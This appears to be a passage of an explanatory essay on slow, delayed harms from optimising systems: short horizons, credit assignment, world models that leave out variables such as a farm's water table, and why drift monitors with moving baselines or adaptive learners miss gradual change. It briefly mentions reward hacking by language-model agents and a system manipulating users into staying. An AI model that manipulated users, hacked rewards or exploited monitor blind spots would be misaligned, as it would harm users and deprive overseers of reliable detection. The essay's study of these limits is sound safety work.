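One message brings a gain of 1 and a lasting harm of 0.02 per day. Over 30 days the harm adds up to 0.6, so a system with a 30-day horizon calculates a net gain of 0.4 and sends the message. Over 100 days the harm is 2, so a system with that horizon would calculate a net loss of 1 and not send it. The break-even horizon is 50 days. Discounting has a similar effect. The total discounted harm from a message is 0.18 at γ = 0.9, 1.98 at γ = 0.99 and almost 20 at γ = 0.999.

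If the 30-day system sends a message every day, the burdens accumulate. By day 51 they subtract a full point a day, which cancels that day's gain. By day 101 the running total is back to zero, and by day 200 the app is losing about 3 points a day. The falling score doesn't stop the system, because skipping today's message would not remove the burden from earlier ones. Over the next 30 days, sending it still adds 1 point and subtracts only 0.6, so each decision is right by the system's objective.

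Fixed-length episodes add another distortion. Even if an episode lasts 100 days, a message sent with fewer than 50 days left loses less than it gains before the episode ends. The system would avoid sending messages in the first half of the episode and send them in the second.

### Tracing a late outcome to its causes

A long horizon is useful only if the system can learn which actions led to the late result. Marvin Minsky described this *credit assignment* problem in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as learning, from finite experience, how much an action influences an outcome. It notes that most methods use closeness in time as a clue, so actions just before an outcome get the credit even when a much earlier one was responsible. If a viewer closes their account after six months of click-bait,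 such a method will attribute the loss mostly to the last few videos.

Delay makes an action's long-term value harder to estimate with either of the two standard methods. *Temporal-difference learning* updates the estimate for each step using the next reward and the current estimate of what follows, so information about a late outcome reaches earlier steps only through a long chain of estimates. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct the resulting bias grows exponentially with the delay. *Monte Carlo* learning waits for the complete outcome, but then has to average over everything else that might have happened in between.

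Early signals can be much easier to detect than late ones. As a rough example, suppose a change to a feed raises the share of recommendations clicked from 5% to 5.5%, but cuts each person's viewing over the following year by one hour. Suppose too that the standard deviation of yearly viewing across people is 100 hours. By a common rule for sizing experiments, detecting the extra clicks takes about 32,000 recommendations in each group, which a large site makes in seconds. Detecting the lost hour takes about 160,000 people in each group and a year of waiting. Tracing the loss to one kind of video among thousands would take far more people.

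Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same argument about chatbots that people consult on their relationships and long-term goals. Regret or progress towards a goal shows up late and is hard to observe at scale, so training tends to rely on signals that are frequent and available, such as whether a rater liked the reply. They base this argument on the incentives in training and do not test it with an experiment.

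Credit assignment is difficult even within a single task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in one set-up, AI agents fixing software took an average of 64 turns per task, with a single reward at the end. If a wrong step at turn 3 makes the task fail, the simplest methods penalise dozens of correct later steps as much as the wrong one. Zhang also proves that a record of a system's actions may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a tutoring system gives hints to half its students, chosen by some trait missing from the record, and everyone passes. The students who got hints might have failed without them, or the others might have failed with them. The records would be identical, so no amount of such data could distinguish the two cases, although giving hints at random would.

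Researchers have made progress on delays within an episode. Arjona-Medina and colleagues train a model to predict an episode's total reward from the whole sequence of events, then move the reward to the steps that changed the prediction. This leaves the best policy unchanged and greatly speeds up learning on tasks with delayed rewards. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) used a different method to improve language agents' success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points, but still describes assigning credit to decisions far from the final outcome as a central challenge. Neither method helps with a harm that arrives after the episode ends, because there is no late reward to redistribute.

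### When harm comes back as lower reward

If unhappy users eventually leave, the lost revenue may push a company to change course. In that case, a short horizon would delay the correction but not prevent it.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google studied "ads blindness", in which people who see poor adverts become less likely to click on any. Google showed two groups different adverts for months, then gave both groups identical ones. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what people had learned earlier. As a result, Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reports that both users and the business benefited. The ranking system had not detected the problem. Google's staff had to design studies, which typically ran for about three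 months each, and then build the results into the objective.

The harm from extra adverts can build slowly, as two experiments at Pandora, an internet radio service, show. In the first, Pandora gave nine groups of listeners different numbers of adverts for 21 months, covering almost 35 million people. Goli and colleagues found that the effect on listening was three times as large as a month-long test would have shown. More adverts also led more people to pay for the advert-free version, so Pandora earned income from some of the listeners' annoyance. In the second experiment, with over seven million users, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* found that subscriptions settled at their new level in less than six months, while listening took more than a year. A test that ended after six months would have captured nearly all the gain in subscriptions but only part of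 the loss in listening.

Small losses from many separate changes can also escape notice if no single test is large enough to detect them. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook measure the combined effect of such changes over a longer period by keeping a *holdout group* of users who receive none of them. This is a good way to catch harms that build up in the users themselves.

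A harm can lead people to correct the system that causes it only if it lowers something in the objective while data are still coming in, and does so clearly enough for someone to trace the cause. There must also be time left to recover. Ad blindness met all of these conditions once Google looked for it.

Measurements of how a system affects its users often miss harms to other people. Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment comparing groups of users can't capture the effects on advertisers or publishers. The podcast model by Zhang and colleagues assumes that each user's outcome depends only on the recommendations that user received. If a feed spreads a false rumour and its users repeat it to everyone they know, people in both halves of an A/B test may end up believing it, so the comparison will show little or no effect.

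Other harms outlast the user's time on the platform. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) shows that if users leave with probability 1−γ in each period, maximising the reward from their whole time on the service is equivalent to discounting by γ. This is a sensible way to forecast users' value to the service, but it leaves out what happens to them after they leave. Someone who quits a feed after a year of bad sleep may have health problems long afterwards, but the feed loses only their future viewing. Trying harder to prevent departures may not help users either, because a far-sighted system could do so by manipulating them into staying.

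The argument fails for irreversible harm, even when the system eventually counts all of it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and essentially rely on trying all possible behaviours. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) objects to the related assumption that later gains can make up for early mistakes. Suppose a system takes an action every day that has a 0.1% chance each time of doing permanent damage. It has a 69% chance (0.999³⁶⁵) of getting through a year safely, and would then have 365 good results to learn from and no bad ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes that in the real world people don't observe the probability of a catastrophe, only whether one occurred.

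Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an algorithm facing such risks must either keep asking a mentor what to do or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. They also show that if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the algorithm can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's. The mentor, who already knows what to avoid, corrects the algorithm before any reward has fallen.

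## How the limits of a system's model hide risks from it

A system with no mentor to correct it can only avoid the harms that its own world model lets it predict. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) give the example of a self-driving car that speeds through a puddle and soaks the people on the pavement. The car is designed to minimise travel time, so full speed is its best choice, and it arrives as intended. They call undesired effects that occur alongside the intended ones *negative side effects*, and trace them to models that leave out parts of the environment.

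The car that drives through the puddle needs a better model if it can't predict the splash, and a different objective if it predicts the splash but its objective doesn't penalise it. Saisubramanian and colleagues recognise this difference when they describe a robot that observes the scratch it has made on a wall but has no information that people dislike scratches. Side effects can also occur when the objective is fine. In Boston, self-driving cars with a sensible rule against hitting obstacles stopped for seagulls that wouldn't move. The cars lacked the information that edging forward would startle the birds away, which their developers later added.

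Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties:

| Property | Possible values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A splash is fairly mild, but missing a construction worker's hand signals is critical |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Someone can repaint a marked wall but can't restore a broken vase |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Every road to the destination may have puddles |
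| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot pushing a box dirties rugs often in a house full of rugs |
| Stochasticity | Certain or probabilistic | A robot that slips may scratch the wall only some of the time |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot may or may not have a sensor that registers the scratch |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or doesn't | The seagulls stopped the cars, but the puddles didn't |

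The list does not include timing. Slow harms usually don't affect the system's task, and Saisubramanian and colleagues note that such side effects are hard to identify during design. They mention that recommenders and decision-support systems may have delayed effects on health, cognitive ability or the climate, but leave these effects to future research.

Many proposed remedies penalise a system for changing its surroundings, but they mostly work only if the system's model includes the relevant surroundings. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's idea of holding every omitted attribute constant has the same limit, because a system can't deliberately hold constant something that its model doesn't contain. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein suggest that people change the environment instead, for instance by rolling up a rug before a robot starts work, but this requires somebody to have noticed the problem.

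### Information that never reaches the model

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested what happens when a model lacks a variable that matters for safety, in this case temperature. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The researchers trained one world model on ordinary camera images and another on both ordinary and infrared images. For each model they trained a *safety filter*, which checks planned actions and overrides those it predicts will end in failure. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while the filter with only the ordinary camera failed to prevent burning in 85% of them.

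An engineer writing a model by hand could include the wax's temperature as a variable and have the system estimate it, with a margin of error, from its sensors. Kim and colleagues call such a variable a known unknown. A learned model builds its variables from its training data. If the data barely reflect temperature, the model may have no variable for it, in which case the system can't represent uncertainty about it.

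In the second experiment, the camera could detect the harm only after it had happened. The arm tipped an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera-only model easily recognised spilled rice, but it put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor added, the model made that mistake only once. Many slow harms are more like the rice than the wax because they are obvious by the end but hard to foresee. Both experiments involved only short delays, so they show the effect of missing information but don't test the effect of a long wait.

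Sometimes a system receives information about a risk but discards it. A world model typically has an *encoder*, which compresses raw observations into a short internal description. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, point out that an encoder may give a safe situation and a dangerous one the same description, and then no safety filter working from that description can tell them apart. A second encoder that reads the raw observations can recover what the first one dropped, but not what the sensors never recorded. The paper also cites a finding that a model trained to predict its own next description can do so perfectly while discarding every unstable mode of the system it models, roughly the patterns that grow over time.

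### Models built for the score

Researchers often discard information on purpose. No system can represent everything, and Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose that a model should spend its limited capacity on whatever helps with planning. A planner commonly starts with a rough guess, v, of how much future reward each situation is worth. It then improves the guess by using its model to look one step ahead:

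new value of s = expected value of r(s, a) + γv(s′)

Here a is the action the policy takes in situation s, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the situation that follows. Two models are *value equivalent* for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions v if they produce the same new values for every policy and every function in those sets, even if they differ in every other way.

Adding policies or functions leaves fewer models that are value equivalent, and only a perfect model is value equivalent for all possible policies and functions. Grimm and colleagues found in experiments that models trained for value equivalence led to better decisions than models trained to predict every transition, especially when the models were small. They argue that the same principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games without predicting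 what the next screen would look like.

In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) study models that only have to give each policy the right long-run value. Suppose a situation has two parts, x and y, and the value of every policy depends on x alone. They prove that such a model can then give y any behaviour. They also prove that planning with a model that gets every policy's value right produces the best policy in the real environment. Their example of y is the irrelevant background of an image, but the proof requires only that y not affect the reward, so y could also be something that people care about and the designers left out.

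### A farm and its water table

Suppose a system controls irrigation on a farm, and its reward is the value of each year's harvest. It can pump heavily for a harvest worth 10 or lightly for a harvest worth 8. Heavy pumping lowers the water table by a metre a year, while light pumping leaves it unchanged.

If the farm's well is so deep that it never runs dry, y has no effect on the reward. A model without y predicts every harvest correctly, and the system pumps heavily every year. People in a nearby village with shallower wells lose their water, but the system gets the highest possible score.

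Now suppose the water table starts only 20 metres above the bottom of the farm's well. After 20 years of heavy pumping the well is dry, and every later harvest is worth nothing. Whether leaving out y costs the system anything depends on how many years the objective counts:

| Years counted | Total predicted without y | Total achieved without y | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
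| 20 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 21 | 210 | 200 | 208 |
| 25 | 250 | 200 | 240 |
| 40 | 400 | 200 | 360 |

With a horizon of up to 20 years, leaving out y does no harm, because no pattern of pumping can empty the well early enough to spoil a harvest the system counts. At 21 years the model is wrong about one policy, and at 40 years the system gets 200 instead of a possible 360. Discounting makes the change gradual. If the system counts harvests forever, leaving out y makes its discounted total fall short of the best possible by less than 1% at γ = 0.8 per year, about 10% at 0.9 and 78% at 0.99.

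The objective can therefore shape the *model boundary*, the line between what a model represents and what it leaves out. If designers train a value-equivalent model on 20-year episodes, training does not reward the model for representing the water table, even if a sensor reports its level every day. If they later extend the planner's horizon to 40 years without retraining the model, the system will still run the well dry. Prediction error would not reveal the problem in advance either, because a model without the water table predicts the first 20 harvests perfectly.

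Adding the water table to the model would help the farm but not the village. To earn 360 over 40 years, the system has to pump heavily in 20 of them. The water table still falls by 20 metres, reaching the bottom of the well at the end of the 40 years that the objective covers. The better model lets the system time the damage so that no harvest suffers.

Some models are less selective. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares value-equivalent models with models that generate future images or video. The latter might retain a water gauge simply because it is in the picture, but they can also waste capacity on scenery that has nothing to do with the task. Researchers have developed ways to make models ignore such scenery, but Wang and colleagues warn that a feature's irrelevance to reward is no evidence that it is irrelevant to safety.

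### Which agents have to learn how the world works

The irrigation system can ignore the water table because it has only one goal. A system that has to follow all sorts of instructions can't, because someone might ask it to raise the water table by five metres. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turn this intuition into a theorem. They consider an agent that accepts goals with up to n stages, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1−δ times the best achievable. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

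√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

The method is to offer the agent a choice of bets. Suppose the observer wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door. They give the agent a goal that it can achieve either by having the door open at most k times in a set number of presses or by having it open more than k times. The agent has to commit to one of these with its first action, and a competent agent will usually pick the more likely one. By varying k, the observer finds the value at which the agent switches, which is close to the expected number of openings.

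With δ = 0.1, an agent that can handle 51 stages estimates the probability of an event with a 50% chance to within about 0.11, and one that can handle 501 stages estimates it to within about 0.03. But if an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing damage, the error bound at 501 stages is about 0.002, twice the probability itself, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions and still treat the damage as impossible.

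The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of the world and can eventually get from any state to any other. The second assumption excludes irreversible harm. Richens and colleagues found, however, that the method still works when the agent is somewhat incompetent. In a simulated world with 20 states, the estimates improved as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though the agent failed completely at some of them.

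They prove a contrasting result for myopic agents, meaning here agents that pursue only goals they can achieve with their next action. Even if such an agent always chooses optimally, it may be impossible to learn anything about the environment's dynamics from its policy, and any estimate of a transition probability could be off by as much as 1.

This shows only that a myopic agent's choices need not reveal a world model. The agent may still have one. For example, a recommender that ranks videos by the chance of an immediate click could be built on a language model whose training data included a lot about sleep deprivation. Richens and colleagues also stress that their first theorem proves a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

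*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the first theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds that agents can only partly observe. For agents that act partly at random, the theorem requires a δ below one half, and the estimates from their choices are less accurate. Cifuentes also proved a version for non-random agents that requires competence at far fewer goals, each with only two alternatives.

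The extension to hidden worlds seems too strong, since it applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the real states, so the agent needs the real probabilities to choose between them. If the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden world. Designers usually have to write objectives in terms of what they can measure, so an irrigation system whose goals all concern harvest readings doesn't need to learn about an unmeasured water table that doesn't affect those readings. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might fail if agents also lost points for taking longer, as they do under discounting.

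### Requiring the model to cover the harm

If the objective doesn't bring the right variables into the model, designers could require them separately. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a family of methods that do this by adding two components to a world model. A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* supplies a proof, or a probability bound, that the system meets the specification according to the model. The world model has to cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification but can leave out everything else. Where feasible, it should overestimate the range of possible effects.

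If the farm's specification requires only a harvest worth at least 5 in each of the next 20 years, the water table is not relevant to it, and the verifier could correctly certify heavy pumping. A specification that protected the village's wells would require the model to include the water table. The people who write the specification therefore decide what the model must include. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to express society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, which would give the villagers a say if they were included.

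The modellers then have to work out which variables affect what the specification protects, and they may get this wrong. If they mistakenly believe that the village draws on a different aquifer, they will leave out the connection, and the verifier will produce a valid proof about the wrong model. Cautious assumptions help only with quantities the model already includes. For example, if the modellers don't know how fast rain refills the aquifer, they can assume the slowest plausible rate.

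Dalrymple and colleagues accept that engineers may not be able to write accurate enough models by hand for systems that deal with human users, the economy or sensitive ecosystems. Engineers would have to use machine learning to build those models, so the problems of missing sensors and discarded information would return. It would then be very important to train and check the model against the specification instead of the system's reward.

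Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan certified as safe for n steps under the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1−ε)ⁿ. If each step is a day and ε is 0.1%, this lower bound falls below 3% over ten years, so the guarantee becomes weak over the periods in which many slow harms develop.

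They also argue that an AI system capable of causing catastrophe through complicated, reliable plans would show that accurate models are possible. This argument is less convincing for slow harms, because a system doesn't need to predict a harm to cause it. A feed can erode its users' sleep even if neither the feed nor its designers could have predicted the effect. Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This reply is better suited to slow harms, since a hydrologist who read the irrigation model could at least see that it had no water table.

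### Finding what is missing

Once someone has named a harm, they can check whether a model has the information to detect it. Kim and colleagues measure how much an observation reduces uncertainty about whether the situation is unsafe. In the wax experiment, the ordinary camera removed about 22% of that uncertainty and the infrared camera about 80%. The two cameras looked much closer when judged by accuracy, at 87% and 97%, because most moments were safe and a model could score well by nearly always predicting safety.

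In the rice experiment, the ordinary camera scored 96% on the same measure because spilled rice is easy to see, but the model often failed to foresee the spill. Kim and colleagues therefore also test how well the model predicts several steps ahead. This second test is the important one for slow harms, but it may need years of data. To make up for missing variables, they use extra sensors during training, so that the model learns to represent temperature and can later estimate it from the ordinary camera alone. This made the robot safer but also more cautious.

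Mootz and colleagues measure how often a model fails to distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones. They group recorded situations and actions that the model treats as similar, then calculate the share of safe cases that fall in a group with at least one dangerous case. To block every recorded danger, a filter that makes one decision per group must also block at least that share of safe actions. They compared three designs on a simulated navigation task, and the one with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the smallest share. This supports choosing separately what information the safety check's model includes, instead of relying on whatever the planner's model keeps.

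Another approach, from Wang and colleagues, is to remove or disturb parts of a model's internal state and see whether the system's decisions change. The result depends on how decisions are judged. With a 20-year horizon, no possible change to the water table would alter which plan gives the best harvest, so the test would reveal the omission only if it also ranked the plans by their effect on the village. Wang and colleagues therefore look for changes in safety-relevant judgements, such as a plan's estimated risk, as well as in the chosen action.

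None of these methods will find a harm that nobody has thought of. Labels can narrow the search further. The safety filters described in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) learn from examples of visible hazards and can overestimate the safety of unfamiliar situations. Saisubramanian and colleagues maintain a public collection of side effects from news reports, scientific reports and users. In one case they describe, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman who was sleeping on the floor, a danger that became apparent only after people in Asia began using the product. Such a collection works best for sudden incidents, because a slow harm such as a falling water table may never produce an event that anyone would report.

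Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems to propose specifications, criticise drafts and find cases where two drafts give different answers. For the farm, a language model could list everyone who uses the aquifer and check which of them the specification protects.

### Having the information but giving it no weight

One objection to the concern about missing variables is that language models have been trained on huge amounts of text about depleted aquifers, lost sleep and addictive products, so they may already contain information about most slow harms. The objection is largely right about general knowledge. If a farmer asked how heavy pumping might affect the neighbours, a current language model would probably mention the water table.

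But a system can predict a harm without giving it any weight. Wang and colleagues similarly attribute a failure to the ranking of plans, rather than to the world model, when the predictions are accurate but the planner ignores a known risk. The 40-year irrigation plan fails this way because the system tracks the water table accurately and still drains it. A language model could likewise explain a harm correctly when asked, yet recommend the harmful option because training rewarded something else.

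When models do badly on hidden safety objectives, as in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, the scores alone don't show whether they failed to recognise the danger or recognised it and went ahead anyway. An experimenter could check by asking a model to list the long-term effects of each option before it chooses. If the model lists the harm and still picks that option, teaching it more about the harm is unlikely to help.

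General knowledge also doesn't include local facts. A language model that manages the farm's irrigation may have plenty of information about how aquifers run dry, but it can't detect that the water level in this one has fallen by 12 metres unless somebody measures it and gives the model the reading.

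## Why monitoring systems miss gradual change

Suppose the farm's owner puts a gauge in the well and has software check the reading every day. Heavy pumping lowers the water table by a metre a year, or 2.7 millimetres a day. Rain and the timing of the pumps change the reading by far more than that, so the software could record the whole decline without ever raising an alarm.

A monitor's specification has four parts: a variable (here, the water level), a unit of observation (one daily reading), a baseline for comparison (perhaps the average level before pumping began) and an alarm rule, which sets how large a difference triggers an alert. Each part can be chosen in a way that misses a slow harm, much as an objective can.

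### Two alarm rules

The simplest common alarm rule is the three-sigma threshold. Sigma (σ) is the standard deviation of ordinary readings, and the alarm sounds when a single reading is more than 3σ from the baseline. If readings follow a bell curve, this happens by chance about once in 370 readings. The rule is applied to each reading separately, so a long run of slightly low readings doesn't set off the alarm.

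A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations instead. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the formula for detecting a rise:

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

where yᵢ is how far reading i lies above the baseline, in units of σ, and k is an allowance, often 0.5. The sum starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it passes a limit h, often 5. A mirror-image sum detects falls. When nothing has changed, yᵢ averages zero and the allowance keeps pulling the sum back down. If the level shifts by 1σ, each reading adds 0.5 on average, so the sum reaches 5 after about ten readings.

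| Sudden shift in the level | Average readings until a three-sigma alarm | Average readings until a CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The figure of 44 comes from the chance that a reading crosses the threshold after a shift of 1σ. The reading must fall at least 2σ beyond the new mean, which has a probability of about 2.3%, or one in 44. The CUSUM detects small shifts much faster and raises fewer false alarms. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, adds that setting k to half the size of the shift gives the shortest possible delay for a given rate of false alarms. The three-sigma rule is slightly faster for large shifts, so engineers often run both.

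### A baseline that moves with the harm

Suppose the well's readings have a standard deviation (σ) of 27 centimetres, which makes the water table's daily fall 0.01σ. If the baseline is the average level before pumping, the water table will be 3σ below it after 300 days. Both rules would probably have triggered an alarm long before then. The three-sigma rule has roughly an even chance of doing so within 90 days, because an unusually low reading can cross the threshold while the average is still less than 1σ down. The CUSUM would typically be faster.

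Many monitors use a moving baseline instead. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in online shopping data, describes both designs. One compares current data with a fixed set from before any drift, and the other with data from the recent past. Suppose the well's software compares each reading with the average of the previous 30. Those readings are 15.5 days old on average, so the expected gap is 15.5 × 0.01σ, or 0.155σ.

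| Days of pumping | Fall in the water table | Gap from a fixed baseline | Gap from a 30-day moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 cm | 0.3σ | 0.155σ |
| 300 | 81 cm | 3σ | 0.155σ |
| 3,650 | 10 m | 36.5σ | 0.155σ |

After ten years the water table has dropped by ten metres, but the latest reading is only about 4 centimetres below the recent average. If we ignore the small amount of noise in that average, the three-sigma rule would trigger an alarm about once every 330 days, compared with once every 370 days if the water table weren't falling, so nobody could detect the decline from the alarms alone.

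Switching to the CUSUM doesn't help, because it subtracts an allowance of 0.5σ each day and the gap is only 0.155σ. Someone could lower the allowance, but anyone who knew to look for such a slow drift could more easily fix the baseline.

A moving baseline can also make an alarm fade after it has begun. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) describes simulations of AI agents that delegate work to one another. As an agent's use of tools drifted, its anomaly score peaked at 0.39, then fell to 0.27 as the drifted behaviour entered the history the monitor used for comparison. A longer window weakens this effect, since a 365-day average would put the gap at the well at 1.83σ. However, *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that large windows may miss rapid changes, while small windows are better at catching sudden changes but may miss gradual ones.

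Designers have good reasons for letting a baseline move. A fixed baseline would set off an alarm at the well every dry summer, and after a harmless permanent change the alarm would continue until someone reset the baseline. Comparing each reading with the same week of the previous year would avoid the seasonal alarms and still show a gap of 3.65σ.

Even a fixed baseline helps only if someone sets it before the damage. If someone installs a gauge after the water table has fallen 12 metres, the software will treat the depleted level as normal. Fisheries scientists made a similar mistake when they judged heavily depleted stocks against the stocks they remembered from the start of their careers.

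### How fast a drift has to be

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) measures how fast a robot's sensor readings must drift for software to detect it. Hong trained a controller for each of four simulated robots, along with a world model that predicts the next readings from the current readings and action. Unusually large prediction errors are supposed to show that something has changed.

Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps. After 300 normal steps, Hong added an offset to the velocity readings and increased it by a fixed amount, ε, at every step. Hong repeated this for 16 values of ε between 0.0001 and 0.5. Three kinds of detector compared the prediction errors with their level before the drift. One tracked a running average of the errors, another tracked how much they varied, and the third checked for individual errors that were unusually large.

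For all four robots, the detection rate climbed steeply from about 0% to about 100% as ε increased. The value of ε at which this happened depended on the detector's settings. For one robot, it ranged from 0.0003 to 0.004 with the running-average detector. A larger and more accurate world model made almost no difference. Hong's explanation is that the detector measures errors relative to their normal variation, and a better model shrinks both.

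The threshold must also depend on the length of the run. At ε = 0.0001, the added error reaches only 0.07 by the last step. Because the detectors used a fixed baseline, some of the drifts they missed might have triggered an alarm in a longer run. The result therefore shows only how fast a drift must be to be detected within 700 steps.

Hong also tried a periodic drift, in which the added error rose and fell in a regular wave around zero. None of the detectors caught it at any intensity. Hong attributes this to positive and negative errors canceling over each cycle, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the prediction errors are squared, so they can't cancel, and the third detector doesn't average anything.

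The size of the drift may matter too. The periodic error never exceeded 0.5, whereas a steady drift at the thresholds just mentioned reaches between 0.2 and 2.8 by the end of the run, although Hong reports that 0.5 is far above the ordinary noise. Another possible explanation is that the model predicts each reading from the previous one. If both contain nearly the same error, the prediction will look accurate, much as the falling water table looks normal beside last month's average. Slow harms usually accumulate instead of reversing every hundred steps, so the periodic result is less relevant to them than the rest of the study.

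One of the robots, a one-legged hopper, often fell over before any detector could respond. At ε = 0.05 it fell after an average of 25 steps of drift, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. The hopper fell in about half of runs even with almost no drift, but the drift made it fall sooner. A monitor can miss a harm with a threshold in the same way if the damage is complete before the monitor has enough evidence.

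Hong reports that the CUSUM gave false alarms more than 95% of the time when there was no drift, because the method assumes that ordinary variation stays the same over time, and the variation in the model's prediction errors does not. Part of this figure may reflect the length of the runs. If Hong counted every run with at least one alarm, even the textbook CUSUM, which gives a false alarm every 465 readings on average, would give one in about 78% of 700-step runs.

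The textbook figures also hold only if each reading is independent of the last. Bourazas shows that if each reading instead retains half of the previous one's deviation, a CUSUM designed to give a false alarm every 200 readings gives one every 38. The usual remedy is to model how readings depend on earlier ones and apply the CUSUM to the model's prediction errors.

### When the system adapts before the alarm

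Hong's detectors monitored a model that stayed the same while the sensors drifted. Many deployed systems keep learning, which can remove the evidence a monitor relies on. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) studied a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, which learned the right answer after each case. An external CUSUM added up its mistakes and triggered an alarm if the sum reached a limit. If the world changes and the classifier's old rule stops working, it makes mistakes more often and the sum rises. A bigger change should trigger the alarm sooner, but it also makes the classifier adapt faster, so the mistakes may stop before the sum reaches the limit.

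The classifier was a group of ten decision trees. It updated them continually and replaced any tree whose errors had risen. Minato and colleagues simulated sudden changes of different sizes. With the alarm limit at 25, the monitor detected none of the changes that raised the error rate by less than 11 percentage points. It detected 92% of those that raised it by about 33 points, but only 4% of those that raised it by 50 points, for which the sum peaked at 19 on average.

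To find out what had removed the evidence, the researchers replayed the changes with parts of the learning process disabled. Ordinary updates within existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in errors, and the first replacement of a tree for only 0.7%. Even so, replacements could determine whether the monitor caught a change. With a limit of 50 and a change of 33 points, it caught none of 100 changes in the normal system and 49 when the researchers blocked all replacements.

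The effect was just as strong in simulated financial data, where the CUSUM-type monitor detected 0 of 1,080 changes in the adaptive system and 932 in a single tree without the replacement mechanism. A group of trees without that mechanism also kept the evidence visible, but after the largest change in the first set of simulations it was correct about 75% of the time, compared with 98% for the adaptive version. A monitor that compared recent stretches of data, instead of adding up errors, detected 1,063 of the 1,080 financial changes in the adaptive system. Such monitors can raise many false alarms when the data are noisy.

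Minato and colleagues used sudden changes in their controlled tests and left gradual ones largely to future work. Their mechanism could plausibly be stronger for a gradual change, because a classifier that keeps pace with it might never make enough mistakes for the sum to start rising. They found that when a sudden change raises the error rate by less than 12 points, no alarm limit can detect it reliably without too many false alarms. A slow change could stay below that level indefinitely.

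Neither Hong nor Minato and colleagues measured harm. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) explains that drift detection checks whether the process generating the data has changed. Such a change may hurt nobody, and an adaptive classifier that recovers its accuracy without triggering an alarm may have done what its owners wanted.

When a monitor raises no alerts, people may take that as evidence that nothing is going wrong. The feed described earlier, which turned a casual viewer into a devotee of flat-earth videos, could predict that viewer's choices accurately all year if it retrained on fresh clicks every night. A monitor that tracked prediction errors would show no problem during that time, because prediction error doesn't measure what the viewer lost.

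### Medical monitors

In medicine, an undetected change can lead to the wrong treatment. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, warn that a model's performance may decline so gradually that nobody notices without continuous monitoring. They describe research on models that predicted hospital deaths from 1.83 million patient records. The models remained useful for over a year before gradual decline made retraining necessary, so a check lasting only a few months might have missed the problem.

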